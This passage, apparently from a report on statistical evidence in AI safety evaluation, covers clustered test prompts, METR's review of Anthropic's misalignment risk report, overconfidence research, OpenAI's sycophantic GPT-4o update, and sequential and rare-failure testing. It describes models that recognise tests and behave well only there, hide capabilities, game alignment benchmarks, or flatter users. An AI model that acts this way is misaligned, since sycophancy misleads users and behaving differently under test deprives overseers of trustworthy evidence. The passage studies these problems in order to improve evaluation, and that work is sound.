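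Rough probabilities are still useful for comparing doubts. In the three-part example, raising the weakest subclaim from 60% to 80% increases the product from 43% to 58%, while making the strongest certain increases it only to 48%. This ranking is more reliable than the final figure because moderate errors in the estimates don't change the order. Barrett and colleagues also found that estimating confidence can improve a safety case even when the resulting number is doubtful.

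They recommend that people outside the company search for objections, since developers have a motive to show that their system is safe. They cite an external review of a missile defence system in which the reviewers found a risk of accidental launch. One person involved said this was partly because the reviewers were not trying to confirm that the system was safe.

### METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment argument

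Anthropic makes a multi-legged argument in its August 2026 risk report, with eight main claims about misalignment. Three of these are that severe misalignment is very unlikely to exist undetected, that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from several forms of misalignment.

Anthropic claims that undetected misalignment is "very unlikely", but none of its four supporting arguments is strong enough to establish this alone. From its experience with earlier models and from its alignment assessment, it concludes that such misalignment is "unlikely". From adversarial training experiments and from the way it trained these particular models, it concludes only that it is "somewhat unlikely". Together, the four arguments can support "very unlikely" only if they are at least partly independent.

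As an illustration, if four independent arguments each left a 20% doubt, together they would leave 0.16%. But if there were a 5% chance of a problem that defeats all four, such as a model that recognises tests and behaves well in them, the combined doubt would be just over 5%. A fifth argument with the same weakness would barely reduce it.

Cotra describes another way the arguments may be linked. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether their training has taught the models to game those benchmarks. If it has, the alignment assessment adds little to what the developer already knew about the training.

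Jurkovic and colleagues, who reviewed this part of the report for METR, thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They considered the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

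In terms of the two-part bound, METR accepted that a misaligned model of this generation probably couldn't cause a catastrophe, but not that the probability of misalignment was very low. Because the first claim limits the damage if the alignment argument is wrong, better scores on the same alignment tests would have done little to strengthen METR's conclusion.

The evidence about capabilities does not depend on whether the model has good intentions, but it isn't completely separate from the alignment evidence, because a model that recognises tests could hide its abilities as well as its aims. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its argument that the model may have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes, and notes that capabilities might change suddenly as models grow. A conclusion that depends on limited capabilities applies only to the models assessed, so the company has to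 establish it again for each more capable one.

After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of its public report, Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring was a less effective safeguard than the public evidence suggested. Someone who had read only the public report would have given the argument about safeguards too much weight.

METR's agreement with Anthropic should not count as a separate argument for low risk. Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked from Anthropic's own account of its evidence. Having a second team analyse the same material is one form of diversity. The reviewers could find gaps in Anthropic's reasoning, but a test error that was not apparent from the report would have misled them too.

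## Keep decision-makers' confidence in line with the evidence

The people who approve a release usually judge its safety from summaries of the tests and perhaps an outside review, and they seldom redo the calculations in the safety case. Repetitive tests may make them much more confident even though such tests add little information. The evidence for this comes from experiments in psychology and economics, most of them on students, sports fans and members of the public.

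### How extra information affects confidence

In the classic experiment, Stuart Oskamp's *Overconfidence in Case-Study Judgments* (1965), 32 clinical psychologists and psychology students read a young man's case history in four parts. After each part, they answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about him and estimated how likely they were to be right. Guessing would have got 20% right. Between the first part and the last, their accuracy rose from 26% to 28%, while the accuracy they expected rose from 33% to 53%.

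The experiment has its own clustering problem because all 25 questions were about one man. If his case history contained few clues to the answers, reading more of it could not have helped much. *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence* (Tsai, Klayman and Hastie, 2008) reports three studies in which confidence again rose more than accuracy as people received more information.

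In *more information makes you more confident if not more accurate* (The Health Care Blog, 2011), the psychologist Art Markman describes a study in which people who knew college football well predicted the winners of games from team statistics, without knowing which teams were playing. With six statistics per team, they picked the winner 63% of the time and were 68% confident on average. With 30 statistics, their accuracy rose four percentage points to 67%, while their confidence rose 11 points to 79%.

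Tsai and colleagues suggest that people don't account for their limited ability to use extra information. Markman adds that when people have more facts, they are freer to pick the ones that fit what they already believe.

Extra information can make predictions worse. In *The illusion of knowledge*, Hall, Ariss and Todorov asked people to predict the results of professional basketball games from the teams' win records and half-time scores, and told half of them the teams' names as well. Across four experiments, the extra knowledge could lower accuracy while raising confidence.

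However, the effect depends on the task. When people estimate a range for an unknown quantity, more information sometimes leads them to give wider ranges and better predictions, which makes them less overconfident. That may be a reason to ask board members what range of harm rates they consider plausible, and not only whether they think the model is safe.

### Counting the same evidence twice

In the football study, each new statistic contained at least some new information. But when a laboratory adds prompts from old templates, much of what it adds is repetition. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, tested whether people notice repetition when they have everything they need to correct for it.

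Participants, mostly students, estimated how many items were in an imaginary container, and earned more the closer they came. Four computers, A to D, each produced an independent estimate of equal quality. One group saw all four estimates. The other group saw A's estimate and three averages: A with B, A with C, and A with D. In one round the computers produced 12, 9, 10 and 0, so the second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6.

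Both groups had the same information, and the best estimate for both was 7.75, the average of the four original numbers. Someone in the second group who averaged the numbers on the screen would get 9.88, because computer A's estimate is part of all four numbers and so gets a weight of 62.5% instead of 25%.

Enke and Zimmermann measured the mistake on a scale from 0 (correcting completely for the repetition) to 1 (ignoring it). The median was 0.68 in the group with repeated information and 0.05 in the group without it, with 47 people in each. Everyone had first passed a quiz on how the computers combined the numbers, so the mistake wasn't due to missing instructions. The mistake cost the group with repeated information almost half of what people typically earned for accuracy.

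Tripling the rewards made people spend longer on the task but hardly changed the median, which was 0.65. Most people either corrected for the repetition almost fully or ignored it almost fully, so the median can move a lot if a few more people fall on one side. In another group of 46, who did the same task but could start whenever they had finished the instructions, the median was only 0.24. The evidence that people make this mistake is therefore stronger than the evidence for how large it is.

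The researchers also found conditions in which the effect disappeared. With only two computers and one average, the median fell to 0.00, although participants could get the right answer by copying one of the two numbers they saw. When the researchers kept the two computers but showed four numbers, all calculated from the same two estimates, the median rose to 0.25, even though copying one number would still have given the right answer. In the full four-computer task, the median was 0.02 when people alternated between rounds with and without repetition, which drew attention to the difference.

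An evaluation report can create the same problem. If the laboratory breaks down its 3,000 prompts by policy area, then by tone, then by the supposed reason for asking, the board sees three charts of the same outcomes. The charts may help someone find weak spots, but if none of them shows a problem, the three together are no stronger evidence of safety than one alone.

Enke and Zimmermann measured people's estimates, not how sure people were of them. In their task, double counting moved estimates toward computer A's report, making them too high in some rounds and too low in others. In a safety evaluation with no failures, the repeated message is always favourable, so double counting would make the model look safer than the evidence justifies.

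Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, measured how strongly people agreed with a claim, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each of their five experiments had 240 participants in three groups. A comparison group read one article for the claim and one against it. The other two groups read four articles for it and one against. The four favourable articles cited four different sources in one group and the same source in the other. The table shows how much higher agreement was in these two groups than in the comparison group.

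| What people read | Four sources | One source, cited four times |
|---|---|---|
| News articles about Japan's economy | +15 points | +13 points |
| Student essays about a Swedish tax policy | +12 | +11 |
| News articles about Japan's economy, with a question about the sources before the rating | +14 | +11 |
| News articles about a bear on a school campus | +23 | +4 |

In the three experiments on economic topics, citing one source four times raised agreement about 85% as much as citing four sources. The difference was not statistically significant in any of the experiments, but each experiment alone could have missed a difference of several points. Most participants could pick out the sources they had read about, so forgetfulness does not explain the result.

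In the remaining experiment, Yousif and colleagues first asked people whether articles with different sources were more believable than articles that shared one. Half said they were. Among these people, agreement rose by 20 points when the articles had four different sources and by 14 points when they repeated one source. Yousif and colleagues concluded that people are persuaded by repetition even after rejecting it in principle. But this comparison involved only 79 people, and its result is compatible with their discounting the repeated source by anything from zero to about 15 points.

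Readers may also have good reason to trust a source that many writers cite, since those writers may have chosen it for its quality. But a program filled each of the laboratory's prompt templates 25 times, and that repetition is no sign that a template is a good test.

### When people discount repetition

People corrected well for repetition in the bear experiment. When four articles quote the same student who saw a bear, it is obvious that only one person saw it. A harm rate is more like an economic forecast, because nobody observes it directly and readers have to trust someone's inference.

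People also seem to discount repetition when there is more of it. In *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus* (2025), Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues showed people up to ten invented social media posts in favour of genetically modified crops, and one against. The posts cited either different experts or the same expert each time. The first three extra posts raised agreement in both groups. After that, agreement kept rising among people who saw new experts and levelled off among those who saw the same one. The pattern was similar in a second experiment with posts opposing the crops.

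Confidence based on repeated evidence may also have diminishing returns, so we can't assume that a board keeps growing more certain as the number of prompts increases. But the researchers excluded participants whose answers showed they had misremembered how many experts they saw. The levelling-off therefore describes people who had noticed the repetition, whereas someone who reads "3,000 prompts, no failures" can't see whether the prompts repeat each other.

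Earlier results were mixed. Connor Desai and colleagues cite an experiment in which only 23% of participants consistently gave more weight to different experts than to one repeated expert.

Explaining where evidence comes from can help people weigh it. *How can we get better at telling misinformation from reliable expert consensus?*, the University of New South Wales's account of an earlier study by Connor Desai's team, describes an experiment in which some people learned that the sources had used different data and methods. These people found several sources more convincing than one repeated source. The same happened with opinion polls when it was clear that the pollsters had worked separately. Even then, people did not discount the repeated source completely.

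In the first of those experiments, the explanation went to people who saw several sources, so it may have worked by raising their trust in independent evidence rather than by lowering anyone's trust in repetition. A laboratory that writes new templates should therefore say that they are new and who wrote them, since readers may otherwise give them too little weight.

None of these experiments asked anyone to judge an AI evaluation, so the claim that more tests make safety boards overconfident is an inference from other fields. Board members can take more time than the participants had, consult statisticians and ask for the raw data. But their evidence is far more complicated, and they often have a commercial reason to be satisfied with it. These differences could make the effect smaller or larger.

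An inexpensive experiment could measure how much extra test volume misleads reviewers and whether better reporting helps. One group would read a report of 3,000 prompts that produced no failures, and a second would read a report of 6,000 such prompts from the same templates. A third would read the 3,000-prompt report with the number of templates and the upper bound on the failure rate included. Each group would estimate the probability that the model meets the claim, and researchers would compare those estimates with the calculated probabilities.

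### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

In spring 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model, and soon withdrew it because it was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In its first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy*, published in May, explains why the company released the model. Its automated tests "generally looked good", especially those of the model's behaviour, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off. Testers had not been specifically told to look for sycophancy, and none of the company's deployment evaluations tracked it, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

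According to the newsletter Interconnects AI, OpenAI checked the model with automated capability tests, safety tests in high-risk areas, hands-on testing by experts and the trial with users. The newsletter estimates that these checks produced hundreds of separate signals. But if the model would have scored equally well on the automated tests whether or not it was sycophantic, their likelihood ratio for that fault was 1, and running more of them would not have changed that ratio.

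The testers' unease could have been stronger evidence. Suppose that, before release, testers call the model slightly off for 60% of updates with a serious fault the tests don't measure, and for 20% of other updates. Their unease would then triple the odds of such a fault. OpenAI later took a similar view, writing that the testers "were picking up on a blind spot in our other evals and metrics" (quoted in techyes' *Openai chatgpt sycophancy update what went wrong*).

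Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was giving the automated tests and the user trial more weight than the testers' judgment. That fits OpenAI's account, but the account doesn't show that the number of tests influenced anyone. A few favourable results might have led to the same decision. The user trial was also a different kind of evidence from the automated tests, so OpenAI wasn't simply collecting more of the same.

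One case also can't show how much weight testers' doubts deserve. We know about these doubts because the release went wrong. Testers may have had similar doubts about many updates that turned out well, and a company that stopped whenever testers had doubts might delay good releases needlessly. The 60% and 20% above are invented, and OpenAI could estimate the real figures only by recording testers' concerns before every release and checking later which were justified.

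The case shows that a company can have many favourable results, know about a risk and still have no test for it. OpenAI promised to expand its evaluations and let more users try models before release. More tests will help with such faults only if some measure behaviour that the old ones missed.

### What developers disclose

Unlike a board, which can ask for missing information, outside readers depend on what a company publishes. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one outcome with exact numbers of both failures and trials for a harm rate. None of the documents reported how the outcomes were correlated, so readers could not calculate an effective sample size.

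Kaur presents this as an early look and leaves the full audit for separate work. The nine documents include Anthropic's 2023 card for Claude 2, so they don't all represent current practice. Still, developers already have the missing numbers when they run a test, or can estimate them from its results.

Readers can't tell from a percentage how many prompts were tested, even if it has a margin of error. A score of 94.67% ± 0.73 points could come from about 950 independent prompts if the margin is one standard error, or about 3,600 if it is a 95% range. If the prompts are correlated, the actual number of prompts could be much higher than either figure.

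Published results may also differ from the evidence companies use for their own decisions. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks, four of whom worked in industry. Those in industry said that the safety evaluations behind important decisions at their companies relied on red-teaming, user logs and user feedback rather than published benchmarks. Companies rarely share this information.

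The developers often did not know whether anyone used their benchmarks. Only one regularly updated a benchmark. That developer gave each dataset an expected expiry date because companies may train new models on any prompt that becomes public. The other four had not updated theirs since publication and had no plans to. Another developer worried that safety benchmarks could give companies "a false sense" of safety.

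They also disagreed about how to handle conflicting labels. One had held repeated training sessions and group discussions because even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what counts as harm. Another considered such disagreement part of the subject, since views of harm differ across cultures, and wanted benchmarks to include the full range. If developers drop every item on which labellers disagree, a clean result is little evidence of how the model handles borderline requests.

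Five interviews, mostly arranged through the researchers' own contacts, can't show how common these views are. Li and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that people may describe their work in a flattering way. But the interviews give a decision-maker a reason to ask when the developer last updated a test and whether the developer's own safety staff rely on it.

### A short form for the decision-maker

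Kaur proposes a reporting template with 22 entries for each model and each category of harm. A laboratory with 16 policy areas would have to fill in 352 entries per model. A statistician needs most of them, but if people lose track of repetition as they see more numbers, a board is better off with one short page and the template as an appendix.

Besides listing the templates on the page, the laboratory should adjust for them and report the result there. Readers who learn that the prompts came from 120 templates may not make the adjustment themselves, since asking people about the sources before they gave their ratings made little difference in Yousif and colleagues' experiments.

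The table shows such a page filled in for the laboratory's test. The last column shows how the entries would change if the laboratory ran another 25 prompts from each template, again without a failure. Both columns assume that the grading program missed 10 of 100 outputs that people had confirmed as harmful, and that each of 300 sampled user conversations resembled one of the templates.

| Field | 3,000 prompts | 6,000 prompts, same templates |
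|---|---|---|
| Claim | On requests of this kind, less than one output per 1,000 meets our written definition of harm (95% confidence) | Same |
| Failures and trials | 0 failures in 3,000 prompts, one answer each | 0 failures in 6,000 prompts, one answer each |
| Clusters | 120 templates, 25 prompts each | 120 templates, 50 prompts each |
| Effective sample size (ρ = 0.1) | About 880 | About 1,020 |
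| Upper bound, allowing for the templates | 0.20% | 0.14% |
| Known error: the grader misses up to 18% of harmful outputs | Bound rises to 0.24% | Bound rises to 0.17% |
| Known error: templates may not cover up to 1% of real use | Bound for real use is 1.2% | Bound for real use is 1.2% |
| Errors not measured | Evaluation awareness; other instructions and tools | Same |
| Does the test support the claim? | No | No |

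Doubling the number of prompts leaves the bound for real use at about 1.2%, because nearly all of it comes from the 1% of requests that the templates may not cover. The bound also assumes that the other 99% of real requests resemble the test. Confidence in the bound could be as low as about 87%, because three separate limits must all hold.

The laboratory should state its conclusion in words above the table: "For requests like those we tested, this test supports a harm rate below about 1 in 400. For real use, it supports a rate below about 1 in 80. It does not show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000." A reader who sees only these sentences will understand the evidence better than one told only that 3,000 prompts produced no failures.

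Several entries need care:

- The claim should refer to the harm itself. If it covered only outputs that the grading program marks as harmful, the program's misses would not count against it. Kaur also recommends that developers publish their harm categories, target rates, sampling plans and decision criteria in advance, so that they can't adjust the claim to fit the results.
- The failures and the trials must be in the same unit, either prompts or answers.
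- The upper bound should come from a model of the clustering, such as the beta-binomial. The laboratory can add the ordinary bound of 0.0998% if it states that this applies only to requests generated from its own templates.
- The laboratory should state that the correlation of 0.1 comes from an early version of the model, and show how other values would change the bound.
- Testers' unexplained concerns belong with the errors not measured, even when nobody can attach a number to them. A line reading "two testers found the tone odd, and no test covers this" would have told a board at OpenAI something that the favourable scores did not.

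Kaur suggests that when a harm is too rare for any feasible number of clean tests to give enough assurance, developers say so on the form and name the other evidence they are relying on. Otherwise, a board might think "no harmful outputs in 3,000 prompts" is as reassuring about help with biological weapons as it is about rude replies.

An outside review needs a similar note about its sources, because reviewers who work from the developer's own report, as METR's did, add little separate evidence. For each review, the page could list which tests the reviewers ran themselves and which results they took from the developer.

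Board members can also check their estimates against the calculation. Before reading the results, each writes down the probability that the model is unsafe, meaning that its harm rate is 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 2,000. With a correlation of 0.1, someone who wrote 50% should move to about 32% after the 3,000 clean prompts, and to about 26% after 6,000 from the same templates. A member whose estimate has dropped to 5% may know something that the test did not measure, and should share it with the others. Otherwise, they have probably given too much weight to the number of prompts.

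## Decide whether to stop testing and what to measure instead

The laboratory's 3,000 prompts without a harmful response do not support its claim that the harm rate is below 1 in 1,000, and neither would another 3,000 from the same templates. Before paying for more tests of any kind, the laboratory should work out which decisions the results could change.

### When another batch is worth its cost

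Another batch of tests is worth running only if its results could change the decision and the expected benefit of that change exceeds the cost of the batch. Health economists use the same rule for medical research. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* defines the expected net benefit of sampling as the expected gain from seeing new data before deciding, minus the cost of collecting it. *A Pragmatic Bayesian Adaptive Trial Design Based on the Value of Information* (Dymock, Marsh and colleagues, 2026) proposes recalculating this figure at each planned pause in a clinical trial and ending recruitment once it is no longer positive.

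Suppose the laboratory again calls a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 unsafe and 1 in 2,000 safe. If results within a template have a correlation of 0.1, someone who started at even odds would put the probability that the model is unsafe at 32% after the first 3,000 clean prompts. If releasing an unsafe model is three times as bad as delaying a safe one, release is the better choice only when that probability is 25% or lower, so the laboratory should hold the model back for now.

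Suppose also that a needless delay costs $1 million, writing and checking a template costs $100, and running and grading each prompt costs $5. The table compares two possible next batches.

| Next batch | Probability that the model is unsafe if the batch is clean | Decision if clean | Expected benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 prompts from the same 120 templates | 26% | Hold back | $0 | $15,000 |
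| 3,000 prompts from 120 new templates | 19% | Release | about $100,000 | $27,000 |

Even one failure in either batch would leave the probability above 25%, so only a batch with no failures could change the decision. With the new templates, there is a 32% chance that the model is safe and passes, which saves $1 million, and a 7% chance that it is unsafe and passes, which costs $3 million. The expected benefit is the saving minus the cost, each multiplied by its probability. If a needless delay cost only $200,000 and an unsafe release $600,000, the benefit would drop to about $21,000, and the laboratory should not run the batch.

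Calculating the benefit of one batch at a time can make an evaluator stop too early. If an unsafe release is five times as bad as a delay, the probability that the model is unsafe has to fall below 17% to justify release. One clean batch of new templates brings it only to 19%, but two would bring it to 10%. The first batch alone therefore appears worthless, even though the pair has an expected benefit of about $71,000 and costs at most $54,000. Dymock and colleagues note that looking many batches ahead takes a lot of computing, and suggest first calculating the value of perfect information. In this example, knowing for certain whether the model is safe would be worth about $680,000, so no test that costs more than that is worthwhile.

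A laboratory deciding whether to run another batch of tests should consider what happens while the batch runs. Dymock and colleagues count the effects on patients who receive the existing treatments during a trial, and a laboratory should likewise count the losses from a later release.

All these figures hold only if the test detects failures when they occur. The laboratory's templates may miss up to 1% of real requests, so no batch from them could bring the bound for real use below 0.1%. Under the rule, the laboratory should therefore stop buying such batches to support its claim about real use.

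### How many prompts to write for each template

If new templates are worth buying, the laboratory has to decide how many prompts to make from each. More prompts per template spread the cost of writing it, but each one adds less information than the last. Survey statisticians have the same problem when they choose how many people to interview in each village. Pettersson and Sisouphanthong, in *Cost model for an income and expenditure survey*, find the best number by minimising the cost per interview multiplied by the design effect:

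(c₂ + c₁/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

Here c₁ is the cost of adding a cluster, c₂ is the cost of adding one item to it, and m is the number of items per cluster. The product is smallest when:

m = √[(c₁/c₂) × (1 − ρ)/ρ].

A template costs 20 times as much as a prompt, so with ρ = 0.1 the formula gives √180, or about 13 prompts per template. *Optimal Sample Sizes for Two-stage Cluster Sampling in Demographic and Health Surveys* (Aliaga and Ren, 2006) gives the same figure in a table of optimal sizes. At that cost ratio, the best number would be 44 if ρ were 0.01 and 7 if ρ were 0.3. If a language model could write templates for twice the cost of a prompt, the best number at ρ = 0.1 would be 4.

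The formula minimises the variance of the estimated failure rate, which is the right aim for a test that will find some failures. If the test finds none, the laboratory cares more about the upper bound on that rate. The table shows what $27,000 would buy at ρ = 0.1.

| Prompts per template | Templates | Prompts | Effective sample size | Equivalent independent prompts if clean (beta-binomial) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
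| 4 | 225 | 900 | about 690 | about 780 |
| 13 | 163 | 2,119 | about 960 | about 1,360 |
| 25 | 120 | 3,000 | about 880 | about 1,480 |
| 50 | 77 | 3,850 | about 650 | about 1,340 |

Under the beta-binomial model, the best number of prompts per template for a clean result is about 24, so the laboratory's original 25 was a good choice. With any number from 13 to 25, it loses less than a tenth of the possible information on either measure. Continuing with the same templates would be a mistake. Another 25 prompts from each would cost $15,000 and add the equivalent of about 600 independent prompts, while 66 new templates with 25 prompts each would cost slightly less and add the equivalent of about 810.

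Pettersson and Sisouphanthong warn against treating the formula's answer as precise, because the cost model is crude, ρ is uncertain, and each thing a survey measures has its own ρ. Their survey in Laos covered 15 households per village, although eight or nine would have been best for many of the urban estimates. At a ρ of 0.05, the urban sample was still 94% as efficient as the best design. An evaluator who tests for several harms will also have to compromise, since failures may cluster more tightly in templates about malware than in those about rudeness.

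### Why testing until the result looks good is misleading

Suppose the laboratory runs independent prompts until the 95% upper bound falls below 0.1%. It will stop after 2,995 prompts if there are no failures, about 4,740 if there is one, 6,300 if there are two, and 7,750 if there are three. A model whose true failure rate is exactly 0.1% has a 5% chance of passing at the first of these points and about an 11% chance of passing by the fourth, and it would eventually pass if the laboratory kept testing indefinitely.

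Restarting the count after each failure is worse. If testers allow four attempts at 2,995 clean prompts in a row, the same model has a 19% chance of passing at least one.

In *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, Littlewood and Wright (1997) studied when to stop testing a nuclear reactor's protection system. The operator had volunteered to show with 99% confidence that the system would fail less than once in 1,000 demands, which takes about 4,600 simulated demands without a failure. If the system failed, engineers would repair the fault and test it again. Some people thought it cautious to require the same test after the repair, because this gave no credit for earlier successes.

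Littlewood and Wright showed that it can be too lenient, because an early failure is evidence that the system as a whole is less reliable. If the first failure comes on the 1,000th demand, the repaired system should have to pass 5,635 more in a row, compared with 2,033 if it comes on the last demand. They assume that a repair does not introduce a worse fault, which is harder to accept for a language model because retraining can change its answers to any request. Their totals also rise with each failure in the same way as the laboratory's 2,995, 4,740 and 6,300, so if the repairs achieve nothing, a bad system still has more than the stated chance of eventually passing.

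A sequential test, such as the sequential probability ratio test, lets an evaluator check the results after every prompt and still control this risk. With the laboratory's two harm rates, each failure doubles the likelihood ratio and each clean prompt lowers it by about 0.05%. The laboratory certifies the model if the ratio falls to 1/16 and rejects it if the ratio rises to 4.75. An unsafe model is a sixteenth as likely as a safe one to reach 1/16. If safe models reach it 80% of the time, unsafe ones reach it 5% of the time, however often the laboratory checks the results.

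The sequential test then certifies a model after about 5,500 prompts if there are no failures, and each failure adds about 1,400 prompts. The simplest fixed test takes only 2,995 prompts, but it usually rejects a model with a harm rate of 1 in 2,000. A fixed test that passes such a model 80% of the time, and an unsafe one 5% of the time, takes about 19,400 prompts and allows up to 12 failures. By the standard approximation, the sequential test takes an average of about 12,400 prompts when the model is safe, 36% fewer.

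That is close to the saving Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* They treat a capability's absence as the claim that the model's success rate is below some threshold. When the capability is absent, their sequential test needs up to 40% fewer trials on average than a fixed-size test with the same guarantees. They also found that several widely cited evaluations reporting no dangerous capability were too small to support the policy claims that accompanied them.

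These savings assume independent prompts. If the prompts come from templates, the laboratory should use the beta-binomial probabilities to update the ratio after each complete template. It must also choose the two harm rates and the limits before seeing any results.

### Forecasting rare failures from the riskiest prompts

For a harm that occurs once in a million requests, even a sequential test needs too many prompts to be practical. Evaluators can learn more from each prompt by measuring how close the model came to failing, instead of recording only whether a single answer failed.

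The simplest method is to ask the same question many times. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) tested four older or smaller models on 90 prompts from 18 risk categories. With three answers per prompt, many combinations of model and category looked low-risk, and some showed no failures. With 100 answers, failures appeared in many more combinations.

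Broadwater found diminishing returns beyond about 20 to 50 answers per prompt. Multiplying the measured failure rate by the expected number of requests forecasts the number of failures in use, but only for requests like those in the test. The forecast also depends on which answers count as failures. Google's Gemma 3N gave harmful answers 4.2 times as often as OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The ratio rose to 11.4 when Broadwater also counted failures to refuse, and fell to 2.5 when he also counted nonsense.

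The method borrows from engineers who test electronics under heat or vibration to make faults appear sooner. Broadwater raised the temperature, which makes a language model's answers more random. This barely changed the failure rates of three models and lowered GPT-OSS's rate from about 8% to 3%, so raising the temperature doesn't reliably expose failures faster.

Jones and colleagues use the riskiest prompts in a small test to forecast how risky the worst prompt will be in a much larger deployment. They call the probability that a prompt produces the harmful behaviour its elicitation probability, p, and convert it to a score, −log(−log p). Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that many distributions have similarly shaped upper tails. If the scores have a Gumbel tail, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score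 falls in a straight line as the score rises. Jones and colleagues fit that line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to make the forecast.

On such a line, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log p by the same factor. Suppose the laboratory finds that about one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, so it should keep shrinking by a third each time, to 2.67 for the riskiest prompt in 10,000 and 1.78 for the riskiest in 100,000. That last prompt would produce a harmful answer about one time in 60, even if every answer in the laboratory's test had been harmless.

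Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. Their forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts are therefore better for deciding which risks to investigate than for certifying a rate.

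Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword, which an evaluator can calculate directly from the probabilities the model assigns to tokens, the pieces of text it produces one at a time. Measuring the probability that an answer is harmful in any way takes repeated sampling. In a smaller experiment that used repeated sampling, the researchers predicted whether the riskiest prompt would elicit a harmful answer more than half the time, and they were right in 75% of cases.

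The method assumes that prompts in deployment come from the same distribution as those in the test, so it can't forecast new kinds of attack or requests that the laboratory's templates don't cover. The ten highest scores vary by chance, and a small test may not reach the part of the tail where the line is straight. All ten scores might also come from one or two of the laboratory's templates, in which case the line would describe little else.

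### Measuring a failure where it is common

A developer can also make a failure more frequent, measure the higher rate, and calculate the original rate from it. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) does this by reversing the effect of safety training.

Evaluators need versions of a model from before and after a round of training. At each step, they calculate how the training changed the log-probability of every possible next token. They push the log-probabilities in the opposite direction, past those of the earlier version, until failures become common. The position on this path, α, is −1 for the trained model, 0 for the earlier version, and above 0 for the amplified models beyond it.

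In their main example, a model writes code to compare two secret tokens, which work like passwords. It fails if it uses an ordinary comparison, whose running time can leak information. Two thousand runs of either of the two real versions typically show no failures. The researchers measured the failure rate at four amplified positions, using 4,096 runs in total. The logarithms of the four rates lay close to a straight line, which they extended down to the real versions. The resulting estimates were within a factor of about 2.5 of direct counts that had taken roughly 87 times as many runs, though the researchers admit that getting this close was partly luck.

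The full method needs only one amplified position. An automatic scan first searches, without labeled outputs, for a position where failures are frequent but the line has not begun to bend. In the same example, this was α = 4.5, where 124 of 1,024 runs failed. The token probabilities in those failed runs also show how quickly the failure rate changes with α, which gives the slope of the line.

The estimated failure rate depends heavily on the slope because the extrapolation is long. If the failure rate fell fivefold with each step of α, the 12% rate at α = 4.5 would imply a rate of about 1 in 58,000 for the trained model. If it fell fourfold, the estimate would be about 1 in 17,000.

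Across 41 comparisons with direct counts, 37 estimates were within a factor of three. The extrapolation can go wrong in several ways:

- Close to a 100% failure rate the curve flattens, so a line drawn from there gives too high an estimate. The method gives no estimate if more than half the amplified runs fail.
- The path may curve between the amplified model and the real one. The slope at one point can't reveal this.
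- The trained model may fail in ways that the amplified one rarely does. In one such case, the estimate was only about an eighth of the true rate.

That last error is the most dangerous for a safety claim. A second estimate reweights the amplified failures by their probability under the trained model. It does even worse in some of these cases because it can't count a kind of failure that never appeared.

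The laboratory could try the method with its early version and its final model if both use the same set of tokens. An outside evaluator usually can't, because the method requires the full token probabilities of both versions. The method also can't find a danger that safety training never affected, since reversing the training would not make that danger more common. Reichherzer and colleagues tested only one small model, Qwen3-8B, on short pieces of code, so nobody should yet rely on the method to judge how a model behaves in long conversations or responds to requests for help with weapons.

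### Evidence from real use

Testing on real requests avoids the mismatch between test templates and actual use, but failures then affect real people. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on whether the release can be undone. *An Efficient Method for Computing Expected Value of Sample Information* describes the equivalent choice for a new medical technology that looks beneficial. Regulators may approve the technology while researchers collect more data if the approval can be reversed, but it may be better to wait if early approval has large irrecoverable costs.

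The laboratory could begin with a small group of users and have people review 3,000 answers, each to a different user. If none were harmful, the upper bound for requests like theirs would be 0.1%, without any assumption about templates. But if the true rate were 1.2%, the highest rate consistent with the laboratory's tests, the trial would produce about 36 harmful answers. That may be tolerable for rude replies but not for working malware. Releasing the model to everyone could produce 12,000 harmful answers a day at a million daily requests, and if the laboratory publishes the model's weights, it can't take them back.

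Early users may also behave differently from later ones, and attackers may wait for the full release. The laboratory should therefore widen access in steps and set the conditions for each step in advance.

After a full release, a model gets enough requests for very rare failures to occur, but someone still has to find them. Suppose a model causes one serious harm per million requests, and an automatic monitor wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000. At a million requests a day, reviewers would have to find about one real case a day among about 1,000 false alarms. The monitor may also miss the real case, as a grader can in a test.

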